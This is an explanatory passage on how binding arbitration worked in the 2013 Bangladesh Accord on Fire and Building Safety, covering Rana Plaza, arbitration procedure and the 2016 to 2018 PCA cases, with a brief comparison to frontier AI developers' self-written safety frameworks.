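# Binding arbitration in private safety agreements: the Bangladesh Accord and frontier AI developers

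## Private safety agreements and how arbitration works

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Less than three weeks later, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. The Accord was a private safety agreement, a contract in which companies promise an outside party that they will meet certain safety standards. It provided for binding arbitration, in which parties agree in advance to have a private tribunal decide their disputes and to accept its decision as final.

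Rana Plaza's builders put up six floors of shops and offices in 2006, on a former pond and without proper approvals. They later added two more floors, and a ninth was nearly finished in 2013. *Lost in Translation* (Doorey, 2025) quotes Ontario court findings that the structure was too weak for the weight and vibration of industrial machines. Five garment factories were nonetheless operating on the upper floors, above a bank and some shops.

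On 23 April people in the building found cracks in its concrete columns, and a municipal official ordered it closed. The bank sent its staff away. The garment manufacturers' association asked the factories to suspend work, Sentinel Colorado reported that week. The owner, Sohel Rana, then announced that engineers had approved the building, and factory managers told their workers to come back. Some managers threatened to withhold overtime pay, according to *The Bangladesh Accord*, a lecture by Graham Dunning, a London barrister who later sat as an arbitrator in both cases under the Accord. At about half past eight the next morning the power failed and the back-up generators started. Their vibration broke a corner column, and the building collapsed almost at once. Dunning puts the dead at 1,134 or possibly more; the International Accord, which succeeded the 2013 programme, now counts at least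 1,138. Nearly 2,600 people were injured, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Rana Plaza*.

So the danger was no secret on the day. An official had ordered the building shut, and nobody made the order stick.

### Codes of conduct and audits before 2013

From the 1990s, under pressure from journalists and anti-sweatshop campaigners, large retailers wrote codes of conduct for their suppliers and paid for or required audits to check compliance. Loblaw, Canada's largest retailer, had a code that required suppliers to obey local law and keep a safe workplace. Its orders made up about half the work of New Wave, a manufacturer with more than 1,600 employees in Rana Plaza. Loblaw chose a basic audit that cost US$1,200, which the factory paid. For another US$2,000, the same auditing firm would have examined the building's structure. The basic audits in 2011 and 2012 found 30 violations of the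 code, including a missing factory licence, and Doorey recounts that neither Loblaw nor the auditor followed them up.

Survivors and relatives of the dead sued Loblaw and the auditor in Ontario, and lost. *Ontario Court Holds Law of Bangladesh Applies to Rana Plaza Collapse Claim* reports that the Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in 2018, finding that Bangladeshi law governed the claims, most of them were too late, and the rest would plainly fail. Part of the reasoning was that neither Loblaw nor the auditor had undertaken to inspect the structure, according to the summary in Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party*. On that view, the cheaper audit also carried less legal risk, which is an unfortunate incentive in a safety system.

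A United States appeals court had reached a similar conclusion in 2009, in *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.*, published by FindLaw. Workers in five countries, including Bangladesh, argued that Wal-Mart had promised to monitor its suppliers. Wal-Mart's supplier code included the words "Wal-Mart will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection", but they appeared under the heading "Right of Inspection", in a paragraph that set penalties for suppliers that broke the code and none for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect. The judges concluded that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect without accepting a duty to do so.

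Wal-Mart and Loblaw both wrote their codes into supply contracts, so the codes had contractual force. But the supplier made the promise to the brand, so only the brand was entitled to complain if the supplier broke it. The brand could cancel orders, but often preferred not to. The brand also made a public promise about its own conduct, but it wrote that promise alone, chose who would check it, and could rewrite it when it became inconvenient. If the brand makes the same promise in a contract with a union, the union has a right to performance, and the brand cannot change the terms without the union's agreement. Someone other than the brand can then decide disputes over whether the brand has kept its promise.

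One argument for voluntary codes is that a company may announce fewer standards if it fears liability for each one. The first Ontario judge praised Loblaw's programme and thought the law should encourage companies to adopt others like it. Doorey replies that a code protects nobody unless it is enforced, and the 30 unremedied violations are strong evidence for that view. Two days after the collapse, the law professor Alford (2013), in *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights*, singled out the arbitration clause in a draft safety agreement as a key provision. Unions and labour groups had spent months urging retailers to sign the agreement, but only two companies had done so.

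### How an arbitration runs

Suppose a clothing brand has promised a union, in a signed contract, to stop buying from any factory that keeps its fire exits locked. The union believes the brand has kept buying from one.

Whether the union can take this to arbitration depends first on consent. A tribunal's power comes only from an arbitration agreement, usually a clause in the contract itself. According to the International Council for Commercial Arbitration's handbook for judges (ICCA, 2024), each side must accept arbitration of the disputes the clause covers and gives up the right to take them to court. The clause ordinarily applies only to the parties to the contract, so a factory worker who never signed usually cannot start a case. The law makes exceptions, for instance for some people whom the parties meant to benefit.

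Careless drafting can make an arbitration clause invalid. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Belarus found no valid agreement in a clause that named an arbitration centre in Vienna, because two institutions at the same address fitted the description. Many contracts also require the parties to negotiate, or to go before a committee, before either can start an arbitration. If the union skipped that step, the brand can object that the claim is inadmissible, meaning that it has not met the conditions for a hearing, even if the union is right about the fire exits. ICCA notes that many courts let the arbitrators decide this objection.

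The union begins by sending the brand a notice of arbitration that identifies the contract and the arbitration clause, describes the dispute and sets out what the union wants. The UNCITRAL Rules are a standard procedure that the UN Commission on International Trade Law publishes and any parties can adopt. Under these rules, the case starts on the day the brand receives the notice, and the brand then answers.

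Next the parties form the tribunal. They may agree on one arbitrator, but large disputes commonly have three: the union appoints one, the brand appoints another, and those two choose the third, who presides. All three must be impartial, including toward the side that appointed them. If the brand refuses to appoint an arbitrator, an appointing authority (a person or institution given that job under the rules) can do it instead. If the brand doesn't take part, the tribunal can proceed without it. An institution such as the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA), an intergovernmental body in The Hague, may administer the case by handling correspondence, deposits and hearing rooms, but the tribunal decides the outcome.

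The seat is the arbitration's legal home, the place whose courts supervise the proceedings. Those courts can step in when the appointment of arbitrators breaks down, and they can set aside an award, the tribunal's final decision, on grounds set out in the local arbitration statute. Hearings can be held elsewhere, so witnesses in a case with its seat in The Hague can testify in London.

Parties choose the governing law separately from the seat. The tribunal uses this law to interpret the contract and decide what follows from a breach, and it can be the law of a country other than the seat. Parties sometimes forget to choose one or cannot agree, as happened with the 2013 Accord. Under the UNCITRAL Rules, the tribunal then has to determine the applicable law itself, and the parties can spend considerable time and money arguing about it before they reach the safety dispute.

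Procedural rules cover who files what and when. The UNCITRAL Rules leave much of this to the tribunal, provided it treats the parties equally and gives each a reasonable opportunity to present its case. In practice, the arbitrators and the parties first agree on terms of appointment, and the tribunal then issues procedural orders with a timetable. It may decide some questions early, such as whether the claim is admissible, if the answer could end or shorten the case.

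Each side then submits written pleadings with its documents, witness statements and any expert reports. The union in this example needs to prove that the brand kept buying, but the proof is in the brand's own purchase records. The union can ask for specific papers, and the arbitrators can order the brand to hand them over, a process called document production. If the brand refuses without good reason, the tribunal may infer that the papers would have hurt its case. Arbitrators generally need a court's help to compel a witness who is not a party to the contract. A hearing usually follows, where lawyers question the witnesses and experts. How much of this the public sees depends on the rules and on what the parties agree.

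Finally, the tribunal issues a written award, normally with reasons. The award may require the loser to pay money or to do what it promised, depending on the contract and the governing law. Some cases produce several awards, with one on jurisdiction or liability before another on the remedy. The parties can also settle at any point before the final award, in which case the tribunal doesn't rule on the remaining issues.

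The same procedures can be used outside trade disputes. Dunning argues that arbitration can handle disputes of public interest as long as the parties can put the standards into sufficiently certain contractual language. A tribunal can readily decide whether a brand kept buying from a factory after a stated date. It will have a harder time deciding whether a brand kept a promise to "support a culture of safety", and a union that accepts that wording cannot rely on procedural rules to fix it.

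### From an award to a court order

Most losing parties comply with an award voluntarily. If the brand does not, the union needs a court, because arbitrators cannot seize assets. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in most countries enforce arbitration awards made abroad. ICCA counts 172 member states, and UNCITRAL's status table (2026) lists Bangladesh and the Netherlands among them.

The treaty's text, as given in the Centre for International Law's *1958 Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* (2019), protects both the agreement to arbitrate and the resulting award. Under Article II, if one party sues despite the arbitration clause, the court must send the dispute to arbitration when the other party asks, unless the agreement is void, no longer in effect or impossible to carry out. Under Article III, courts must recognise foreign awards as binding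 and enforce them. The winner brings the award and the arbitration agreement, with translations if necessary, to a court wherever the loser has assets. For a clothing brand, that will often be its home country, such as Sweden or Canada. This is much easier for a union than suing in Dhaka and then trying to collect abroad.

The court may refuse on seven grounds only. The losing party has to prove any of the first five:

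- A party lacked legal capacity, or the arbitration agreement was invalid.
- The loser had no proper notice of the case or no chance to present its side.
- The tribunal decided something outside the scope of the arbitration agreement.
- The make-up of the tribunal or its procedure departed from what the parties had agreed or, where they had agreed nothing, from the law of the place of arbitration.
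- The award is not yet binding, or a court with authority over it (normally one at the seat) has set it aside or suspended it.

The court can raise the other two itself. One is that its own law does not allow the subject to be arbitrated, as with criminal cases or divorce. The other is that enforcement would offend the country's public policy. Losing parties often make this second argument, but judges seldom accept it.

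A tribunal's mistake is not among the grounds for refusing enforcement. Even if the tribunal misread the contract or got the facts about the factory wrong, the enforcing court may not substitute its own judgment for the arbitrators'. Because the award is final, a union that loses in a poorly reasoned decision is bound by it, just as a brand would be.

Courts have refused to enforce awards on Convention grounds in only about ten per cent of the cases reported in ICCA's yearbook over forty-five years. That figure excludes the many awards that losing parties obeyed without a court case. However, the Convention lets a state limit its commitment to disputes that its own law treats as commercial. A contract about the safety of other companies' workers does not obviously qualify, so drafters have reason to address this in the text.

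### Mediation, lawsuits and expert findings

Unlike an arbitrator, a mediator can only help the parties look for a settlement, not impose one. If the brand rejects the mediator's proposal, its dispute with the union remains unresolved. A settlement that both sides sign binds them as a contract, but the Singapore Convention of 2018, the treaty for enforcing mediated settlements across borders, has far fewer members than the New York Convention. Bangladesh belongs only to the New York Convention.

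Court judgments and arbitration awards both bind the loser. In court, the state supplies the judge, and the claimant does not need the defendant's consent in advance. Hearings are usually open, the loser can often appeal on the law, and the judgment may guide later cases. In arbitration, the parties choose and pay the decision-makers, they ordinarily cannot appeal on the merits, and later tribunals do not have to follow the award. For a union in one country and a brand in another, the main attraction of arbitration is enforcement abroad, because the New York Convention on arbitration awards covers more countries than any treaty on court judgments.

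An expert's technical finding is narrower than an arbitration award. An engineer can establish that a column in a factory carries more weight than it safely should, but has no power to decide the legal questions of whether a particular brand had promised to act on that finding, whether it acted in time and what it now owes. Parties can agree by contract to treat an expert's finding as final on the technical point, but it is still not an award. A union that wants to hold the brand to the finding will generally have to bring a claim before a tribunal or a court, where the engineer's report may be the best evidence.

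The question now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies publish safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. In most cases, the company writes its own framework and can revise it without anyone else's agreement. An outsider who believes that a developer has broken its framework usually has no contract to rely on and no arbitrator to hear the complaint.

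## The 2013 Bangladesh Accord and its arbitration clause

When Rana Plaza collapsed, unions were already urging retailers to sign a draft safety agreement that had grown out of earlier factory fires. *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network, 2013) traces the draft to February 2010, when a fire killed 21 workers at the Garib & Garib sweater factory in Dhaka. Some buyers said afterwards that they had found safety risks there and stopped ordering, but they had not told the authorities or the factory's other customers, and the factory kept operating. Unions and labour groups then drew up a list of demands, which included expert inspections and public audit reports.

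That December a fire at another factory, That's It Sportswear, killed 29 people. Locked doors blocked the stairs, and many workers fell to their deaths from the upper floors. The factory made clothes for several American companies, including Gap and PVH, the owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger. It had repeatedly passed inspections by Gap's monitors, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Statement Regarding Gap's Refusal to Agree to a Fire Safety Program*.

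A meeting in Dhaka in April 2011 produced a draft memorandum, but the manufacturers and most of the brands did not pursue it. Labour groups kept negotiating with Gap and PVH. PVH signed in March 2012, a few days before ABC News ran an exposé of conditions at American brands' suppliers, according to the International Labor Rights Forum's *ILRF Hails Landmark Bangladesh Fire and Building Safety Agreement*. PVH committed up to $1 million to a two-year programme that would start only when at least three other well-known companies joined (PVH Corp., 2012). The German retailer Tchibo signed a similar text in September, becoming the second of the four companies needed.

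Gap had helped write the memorandum but refused to sign it, rejecting terms that included a binding contract with workers' representatives. In October 2012 it announced its own programme, whose monitoring it would control. In November a fire at the Tazreen Fashion factory killed more than 110 workers, but still no third company signed. Wal-Mart, Tesco, Carrefour and Migros proposed a separate plan with no binding way to resolve disputes. Rana Plaza collapsed on 24 April 2013, five days before supporters of the two plans were due to meet in Geneva to look for a single programme.

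The committee set up at the Geneva meeting could not agree on a joint text by its 5 May deadline, so that day two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, issued their own text and gave companies ten days to accept it. H&M, the largest buyer of clothes from Bangladesh, announced on 13 May that it would sign. Dunning calls its signature the tipping point. Almost forty companies followed within days, including Tesco and Carrefour, which had backed the other plan five months earlier. The contract is dated 13 May, the leaders of the two federations signed on 15 May, and the formal signing with the companies was on 23 May. The number of companies reached 67 by early July and 220 by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

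The collapse persuaded companies to accept an agreement whose main provisions came from the memorandum, with some negotiated adjustments. The companies asked for a programme of five years instead of two, which the unions accepted. In return, the unions dropped a duty to move orders from a failing factory to another one in Bangladesh. The labour groups, which had been full parties to the memorandum, signed the new agreement only as witnesses. The agreement kept binding arbitration. Gap announced on 13 May that it would sign at once if the parties changed only the way disputes were resolved, and it proposed expulsion from the programme as the only sanction. Hensler and Blasi (2013) argued against this in *Making Global Corporations' Labor Rights Commitments Legally Enforceable*. They wrote for the Worker Rights Consortium, one of the witnesses, and had an obvious interest in the argument, but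 their objection is hard to answer. Expulsion may embarrass a company, but it releases the company from the promises it has just broken and does not pay for safety improvements such as fire exits.

### What the brands promised

Only companies and unions were parties to the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013). Factory owners did not sign it, so most of the safety duties were promises by brands to make their suppliers do something.

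Each brand sorted its own suppliers into three tiers, which determined how much of the programme a factory received:

- Tier 1 factories made at least about 30 per cent of the brand's Bangladeshi output by volume. They had inspections, repairs and fire safety training.
- Tier 2 covered the brand's other major or long-term suppliers, which had inspections and repairs. Together with Tier 1 they had to make up at least about 65 per cent of the brand's output.
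- Tier 3 covered factories with occasional or one-off orders, and those where the brand bought less than a tenth of what the factory made. They had a limited first inspection. If it found a high risk, the factory moved up to Tier 2 treatment.

A brand that bought ten million garments a year in Bangladesh would thus need Tier 1 factories to make about three million of them, and Tier 3 factories could make at most about three and a half million. Companies had suggested the tiers, reasoning that a buyer has more influence where it buys more. The drafting was a little loose even here, since Article 9 called for "thorough and credible" inspections in all three tiers.

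Article 4 created a Steering Committee to run the programme. Unions and companies held up to three seats each, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, supplied a neutral chair. The committee hired the staff and approved the budget.

The committee also appointed a Safety Inspector, who could not work for a company, a union or a factory at the same time. Article 8 barred the committee from interfering with the inspector's work, including the timing of inspections and the publication of reports, unless there was clear evidence of malfeasance or incompetence. Without that rule, the two sides could have bargained over an awkward report. Brands could submit their own inspections, but these counted only if the inspector found them good enough, and the inspector still had to direct at least one inspection of every factory. Brands therefore could not rely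 only on audits that left out the building's structure, as Loblaw had done.

The inspector had two weeks to write a report on each factory and up to six weeks to publish it, along with any repair plan. Article 12 set out the brands' main duty. If the inspector found that a factory needed repairs, every brand that used it had to "require that factory to implement these corrective actions", on a mandatory schedule with deadlines. The programme called this list of repairs and deadlines a corrective action plan. Brands also had to require factories to keep paying workers for up to six months if repairs closed the building, and to let workers refuse to enter a building they reasonably believed was unsafe. Labour groups had added the right to refuse when Tchibo signed in 2012, seven months before managers ordered people back into Rana Plaza.

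Under Article 19, the committee published a single list of all the factories, their inspection reports, and the inspector's statements naming factories that were slow to make repairs. It kept confidential which brands bought from which factories, so a reader who learned that a factory was unsafe could not tell from the list which brands it supplied.

Article 21 required brands to promptly start a process of notices and warnings when a supplier refused to cooperate, and to end the business relationship if these failed. This threat could work only on an owner who could afford the repairs, and many were expensive. Article 22 therefore obliged brands to negotiate commercial terms that made it "financially feasible" for Tier 1 and Tier 2 factories to keep their buildings safe and carry out the inspector's repairs. Brands could do this through their prices, loans, joint investments or donor funding,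 or by paying for the work themselves. Article 23 also committed brands to maintain order volumes with those factories for two years, with a broad exception for business that was not "commercially viable" for the brand.

Article 24 required the companies to fund the programme in proportion to their production in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each, or $2.5 million over the five years. That money covered the committee, the inspector and the training but not repairs, so the cap did not limit what a brand might owe under Article 22.

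Some of these promises are easier for an outsider to judge than others. A company has either paid its share of the budget or it hasn't, but two honest accountants could disagree about whether its prices made a repair "financially feasible", because that depends on the factory's accounts and other customers, and on the cost of the work.

### Article 5 step by step

Article 5 covered any dispute "between the parties to, and arising under" the agreement. One party had to file a petition, which the unions called a charge, accusing another party of breaking its commitments. The Steering Committee then had to decide the charge by majority vote within 21 days. Either side could appeal the decision to "a final and binding arbitration process". The winner could enforce the award in the courts of the losing signatory's home country, under the New York Convention where it applied. According to Hensler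 and Blasi, the home country of every company that had signed by June 2013 belonged to the Convention.

The committee stage was meant to be quick, and it made sense to try it first because the members knew the industry and a brand might accept a finding from a body that included other brands. Dunning adds that if the committee found a violation, the brand had a period to correct it. A brand could therefore lose before the committee and fix the factory without the case going to arbitration.

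The weak point was the majority vote, because the committee could tie. Under the governance regulations that the Bangladesh Accord (2013) adopted on 28 June, three company members and three union members had votes. The ILO chair did not, although commentators in May and June had described a committee of seven that included the chair, which would have ruled out ties. A union charge against a brand could succeed only if at least one company representative voted against a fellow company, and a brand could be cleared only if a union representative sided with it. A serious dispute was therefore most likely to end in a tie.

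The regulations allowed either party to go to arbitration if the committee failed to reach a majority. However, this provision appeared only in the regulations. Article 5 itself allowed a party to appeal a "decision" of the committee. After the unions began arbitrations against two brands in 2016, both brands argued that a three-to-three vote was not a decision.

On 10 April 2014 the committee adopted a fuller Dispute Resolution Process. *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2020) quotes its most important provision, which allowed either party to a dispute, or the committee itself, to submit the matter to arbitration if a party was unsatisfied with the committee's decision. They had 60 days from the decision to do so, according to letters that the tribunal in the 2016 cases reproduced in *Procedural Order No. 2* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2017). If a union missed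 that deadline, the brand could have objected that the claim was inadmissible.

The same order shows how the committee handled a charge. It appointed one brand representative and one union representative to investigate. They met the accused brand, exchanged documents with it and reported back, and the full committee then voted. This was a real inquiry, but it was short and run by two people from opposite sides, so it could not be expected to produce findings of fact like a court's.

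### A column that misses its deadline

Suppose engineers inspect a factory on 1 March and find that a ground-floor column carries more load than is safe. The defect is realistic, since Levine and Ambast list critically high stress on columns among the structural risks in the programme's inspection reports. The corrective action plan gives the factory until 30 September to strengthen the column. On 1 October an engineer returns and finds that the factory has not started the work. One of the factory's customers is a Swedish brand that has signed the Accord.

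If the column had been about to fail, arbitration would have been too slow to help. In that case the inspector had to warn the managers, the factory's safety committee and the unions immediately, and the workers could refuse to go in. The example therefore assumes that the building is safe enough to use for now, and that the danger lies in leaving the column as it is.

A worker at the factory could report a safety problem confidentially to the Safety Inspector under Article 18, but she could not file a charge because she was not a party to the contract. The Clean Clothes Campaign could not file one either, because it had signed only as a witness. The inspector could publicly name the factory as slow to fix safety problems, but any charge had to be against the brand, because the factory's owner had not signed the contract.

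The obvious party to file a complaint was a union that had signed, either one of the two global federations or a Bangladeshi union. Another brand could also file one, but a clothing company seems unlikely to accuse a competitor and risk being accused in return. Dunning mentions that the programme's executive director or chief safety inspector could also start a complaint on their own initiative.

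If a union filed its charge on 10 October, the committee would have until 31 October to decide. If the committee tied that day, the union would have until 30 December to start an arbitration. It would then have to prove several things, using evidence from different places.

| What the union must show | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|
| The factory was the brand's supplier | The supplier list that the brand gave the committee |
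| The inspector called for the repair, with a deadline of 30 September | The inspection report and corrective action plan |
| The factory missed the deadline | The engineer's follow-up visit |
| The brand did not require the repair, or did not act promptly when the factory failed to make it | The brand's letters, warnings and later orders |
| The brand's terms left the factory unable to afford the work (for a claim under Article 22) | Prices, builders' quotes, the factory's accounts, any offer of a loan |

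The arbitrators could leave structural questions to the engineers. Article 12 applied where the Safety Inspector had identified a repair as necessary, so the union needed to prove only that the inspector had done so, not that the column was weak. The Accord did not expressly make the inspector's findings final, and a determined brand might have tried to dispute one. But the three arbitrators were trained in law, and Article 12 gave them no reason to recalculate the load on a column.

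The arbitrators had to decide whether the brand had met its obligations. In one of the 2016 cases, the Steering Committee took a strict view of the issue in the first line of the table. It stated that a brand was responsible for any factory on its list of active suppliers within 30 days of the inspection, regardless of the factory's tier or how limited the relationship was, and even if the brand dealt with it through an importer or agent. The Swedish company therefore could not avoid responsibility by arguing that it had placed only a small order through a middleman.

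The hardest issue is what "require" means. It could mean that a brand promises the repair will happen, in which case the missed deadline is itself a breach. It could also mean that the brand promises to demand the repair and to use its commercial power if the factory refuses. Article 21 supports the second reading because it set out what a brand had to do when a supplier failed to cooperate, which would be odd if that failure had already put the brand in breach. If the Swedish brand had written to the factory in April, offered a loan in June and given a formal warning on 2 October, it would have a good defence on the second reading, even though the column had not been strengthened. A brand that had sent one email and kept placing orders as before would have a poor defence on either reading. No tribunal has settled the point, because both of the 2016 cases ended before a ruling on breach.

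If the union won, the tribunal would still have to decide what to order. Hensler and Blasi thought an award could require a brand to comply with its duty to help pay for safety features, such as emergency exits. The contract set no penalties, as Boston Global Forum's *Workplace Safety In Bangladesh (B)* points out, and Article 5 listed no remedies. The law governing the contract, which the parties had not chosen, would largely determine whether the arbitrators could order the brand to fund the column or only to pay damages, and to whom.

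### What the drafters left out

Besides lacking a choice of law, Article 5 named no seat of arbitration, no institution to administer a case, and no one to appoint an arbitrator if the parties could not agree on one.

A good set of procedural rules would have covered the last of these gaps and made the others easier to manage. The Accord needed the UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules, which include a way to find an appointing authority. Instead, the drafters wrote that the UNCITRAL Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration would govern the process, including the choice of arbitrator. The Model Law is a template that legislatures adapt when they write or update their arbitration statutes. It leaves each state to specify who appoints an arbitrator when the parties are deadlocked, so in a private contract nobody has been named to do this.

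The UNCITRAL Model Law and the UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules are easy to confuse, and supporters of the Accord also confused them. Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network wrote that disputes would go to arbitration under UNCITRAL "Model Rules", which do not exist. Hensler and Blasi described the process as governed by UNCITRAL's rules, "the standard procedure for international arbitrations", and everyone probably had those rules in mind.

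Roger Alford, the law professor who had welcomed the draft clause in April, was less pleased with the final wording. On the day the union leaders signed, he wrote in *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* that the clause would have benefited from a quick review by an experienced arbitration lawyer (Alford, 2013). He pointed out that the clause named no seat, so a union would have no obvious court to turn to if a brand refused to arbitrate. He had also never seen the Model Law used in place of arbitration rules. He thought the clause might still work if courts treated the Model Law as the parties' chosen procedure. Any court that received a claim could then send the parties to arbitration, and the arbitrators could decide the seat and the governing law.

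Alford also worried about how much a tribunal could decide. The clause covered only disputes "arising under" the Accord, which seemed to limit it to breach of contract and exclude claims over injuries to third parties, such as workers hurt in a collapse. Brands presumably welcomed this limit. The word "appealed" troubled him more, because arbitrators hearing an appeal might have power only to correct the committee's legal or factual errors. A committee with 21 days to decide and no duty to give reasons would leave them very little to correct. In 2017 the tribunal rejected this narrow reading and held that it could find the facts for itself, according to Dunmore's *International Arbitration of Business and Human Rights Disputes*.

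His last point was that the New York Convention covers arbitration awards but not votes of the Steering Committee. If the committee upheld a union's charge and the brand ignored the decision, the union might have to appeal, despite having won, to get an award that a court would enforce.

The Accord also lacks a sentence declaring that the parties considered it a commercial relationship, an omission Alford did not mention. Such a sentence could have helped in countries that limit the New York Convention to commercial disputes. The drafters instead wrote that awards would be subject to the Convention "where applicable", which does not settle whether it applies in those countries.

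Alford did not think any of this made the clause void. He guessed that the parties would "muddle through" if a dispute arose, and he suggested that they use the implementation plan, which the Accord required within 45 days, to clear up the ambiguities. A team of unions, labour groups and six companies wrote that plan, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Accord Safety Bangladesh announces implementation plan*. The governance regulations that the committee adopted in the same weeks did address the problem of procedure, naming the 2010 UNCITRAL Rules in place of the Model Law. They also required the committee to choose a panel of at least three arbitrators by unanimous vote, so a single member could prevent the panel from being formed. The parties to a dispute would strike names from the panel until one was left.

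The regulations, like the 2014 process, had a more basic weakness. A committee of six had adopted them, whereas the companies and unions themselves had signed Article 5. The regulations also barred the committee from amending them in a way that was inconsistent with the Accord, so it was doubtful whether the committee could replace the procedure in Article 5. The brands in the 2016 cases objected that the committee's procedure was incompatible with the contract, but then agreed to use the UNCITRAL Rules for those disputes only.

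## The two arbitrations of 2016 to 2018

The first test of Article 5 came in 2016, when the union federations IndustriALL and UNI took two fashion brands to arbitration, one in Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) case 2016-36 and the other in case 2016-37. The brands' names are still secret. Most of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from the tribunal's orders, which the PCA published with the names blacked out.

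### Two charges and a tied committee

The unions first filed a charge against each brand with the Steering Committee. In both charges, they alleged under Article 12 that the brand had not required its suppliers to finish repairs by the deadlines in their corrective action plans, and under Article 22 that it had not negotiated terms that let suppliers afford the work.

One brand representative and one union representative investigated each charge. In the first case, both accepted that the brand was responsible for the acts of a former subsidiary. In the second, both found that the brand had lacked a systematic way of managing repairs until early 2016, more than two and a half years after the Accord began.

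They could not agree on whether either brand had broken the contract, and neither could the full committee. In the second case, the minutes record that the three brand members found no merit in the charge and the three union members found merit in it. In the first, the committee stated only that it did not agree on the merits. Yet all its members, including the brands' own representatives, agreed to write to the parties that the unions could now go to arbitration. In the letter they called the outcome a "decision", and that wording soon became important.

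### The claims and the tribunal

The unions sent the first brand a notice of arbitration on 8 July 2016 and the second brand a similar one on 11 October. In each case they asked the tribunal for:

- a declaration that the brand had broken the Accord
- an order that the brand pay the estimated cost of all outstanding repairs into escrow, an account that a neutral third party controls
- hazard pay for people who worked, or had worked, in factories with overdue repairs
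- legal costs and interest

The escrow request addressed two obstacles to a remedy. The factory owners had not signed the contract, so the tribunal could not order them to repair anything. Damages for breach of contract ordinarily compensate the claimant's own loss, and a late sprinkler system had not cost the unions, which had signed, any money. Money in escrow would pay for work on the buildings without requiring the owners to join the case or the unions to show a financial loss.

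Both brands strongly denied the allegations and argued that the claims were inadmissible. They also criticized the arbitration clause, Article 5. The first brand wrote that the clause had deficiencies that might make it "unworkable as a valid mechanism to arbitrate". It then agreed to a tribunal under the 2010 UNCITRAL Rules, but "for the purposes of the current dispute only", and the second brand made the same reservation.

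Perhaps neither brand wanted to ask a court to void the enforcement clause of a worker safety agreement it had publicly signed. Because both brands consented anew to arbitration, nobody had to decide whether Article 5 could have forced an unwilling brand into it. The two sides also filled the gaps that Alford had pointed out in 2013. They chose The Hague as the seat and the secretary-general of the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) as the appointing authority, according to the PCA's 2017 press release, *The Tribunal Issues Decision on Admissibility of Claims and Confidentiality*. Alford had guessed that the parties would find a way to arbitrate despite the gaps, and they did, but only because the brands cooperated.

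Forming the tribunal took almost seven months from the first notice. The unions appointed Hans Petter Graver, a Norwegian professor, and both brands appointed Graham Dunning. The parties could not agree on a presiding arbitrator, so on 5 December 2016 they asked the secretary-general of the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) to choose one. He appointed Donald Francis Donovan, an American, on 3 February 2017, according to the chronology in the PCA's *Termination Order* (2018). The parties had agreed that the same three arbitrators would hear both cases. In March the PCA asked for a deposit of €150,000 per case, which the unions and the brand in each case split equally.

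The cases remained formally separate, and the tribunal planned to issue an award in each. To avoid duplication, the unions filed one set of pleadings for both cases, and the brands filed a joint reply.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 1* (2017) records that the parties had not agreed on a governing law and that the tribunal would choose one after hearing from them. The lack of an agreed law immediately complicated the timetable. The unions called the question of admissibility narrow and offered to file their arguments on 3 April. The brands wanted until 12 May, partly to consult lawyers in Bangladesh and the Netherlands about which law applied. Both sides filed on 24 April. The tribunal also had them start preparing their arguments on breach while it considered the brands' objection to admissibility, so that the objection would not delay the rest of the case.

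### Whether a tied vote was a decision

Article 5 required the committee to decide a dispute "by majority vote" and allowed either party to appeal "the decision". The brands argued that without a majority there was no decision, and so nothing to appeal. They also argued that a decision had to be a document analysing the arguments and evidence in some detail, because otherwise the arbitrators would have nothing to assess. Finally, they argued that the word "appealed" limited the tribunal to checking the committee's work, the narrow reading Alford had worried about in 2013.

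The tribunal unanimously dismissed the objection by letter on 23 May 2017 and gave its reasons on 4 September, in Procedural Order No. 2. The arbitrators pointed out that Article 5 set no requirements for the form of a decision, and they saw no basis for adding any. The 21-day limit suggested that the signatories had not expected a long written procedure. The tribunal in any case considered the committee's inquiry thorough, and the committee had put its conclusion in writing.

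*A Model for Business and Human Rights through International Arbitration* (Desierto, 2017) describes how the arbitrators ruled on the majority vote. If only a majority decision could be appealed, the unions could respond to a tie only by filing the same charge again with a committee that had already considered it. They could escape this "limbo" only if one of the union members voted against the unions' own charge, which would create a majority decision to appeal. The tribunal held that the signatories could not have wanted to encourage such "gamesmanship". It also held that they could not have meant to let a union arbitrate after losing the vote outright but not after persuading half the committee, and the brands had no good answer to this point.

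On the word "appealed", the tribunal noted that the committee was made up of industry people and was not a legal body. The committee examined charges seriously but quickly. The arbitrators therefore saw every reason to think the signatories expected the next stage to have an arbitration's normal powers to find facts and decide questions of law.

If the brands had won, their three representatives on the committee could have kept any brand out of arbitration by voting together, unless a union member was willing to vote against the unions' charge. Article 5 would then have been nearly useless in the disputes where the two sides disagreed most. The ruling doesn't bind later tribunals, but a brand that raised the objection again would have to explain why three arbitrators had been wrong.

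Dzida, Staes Polet and colleagues wrote in *Update on Bangladesh Accord and Landmark Arbitration Rulings*, published on the website of the law firm Freshfields, that brands thinking of signing the next Accord should note the decision and how far their commitments might reach. No tribunal had yet ruled on what those commitments required.

### Why the brands stayed anonymous

From 23 March 2017 the tribunal required the parties to keep even the existence of the cases confidential until it had ruled on secrecy. The brands wanted a blanket confidentiality order, arguing that companies generally expect commercial arbitration to be confidential. The unions pointed to a trend towards openness, particularly in cases that foreign investors bring against governments, and asked the tribunal to allow the brands to be named publicly.

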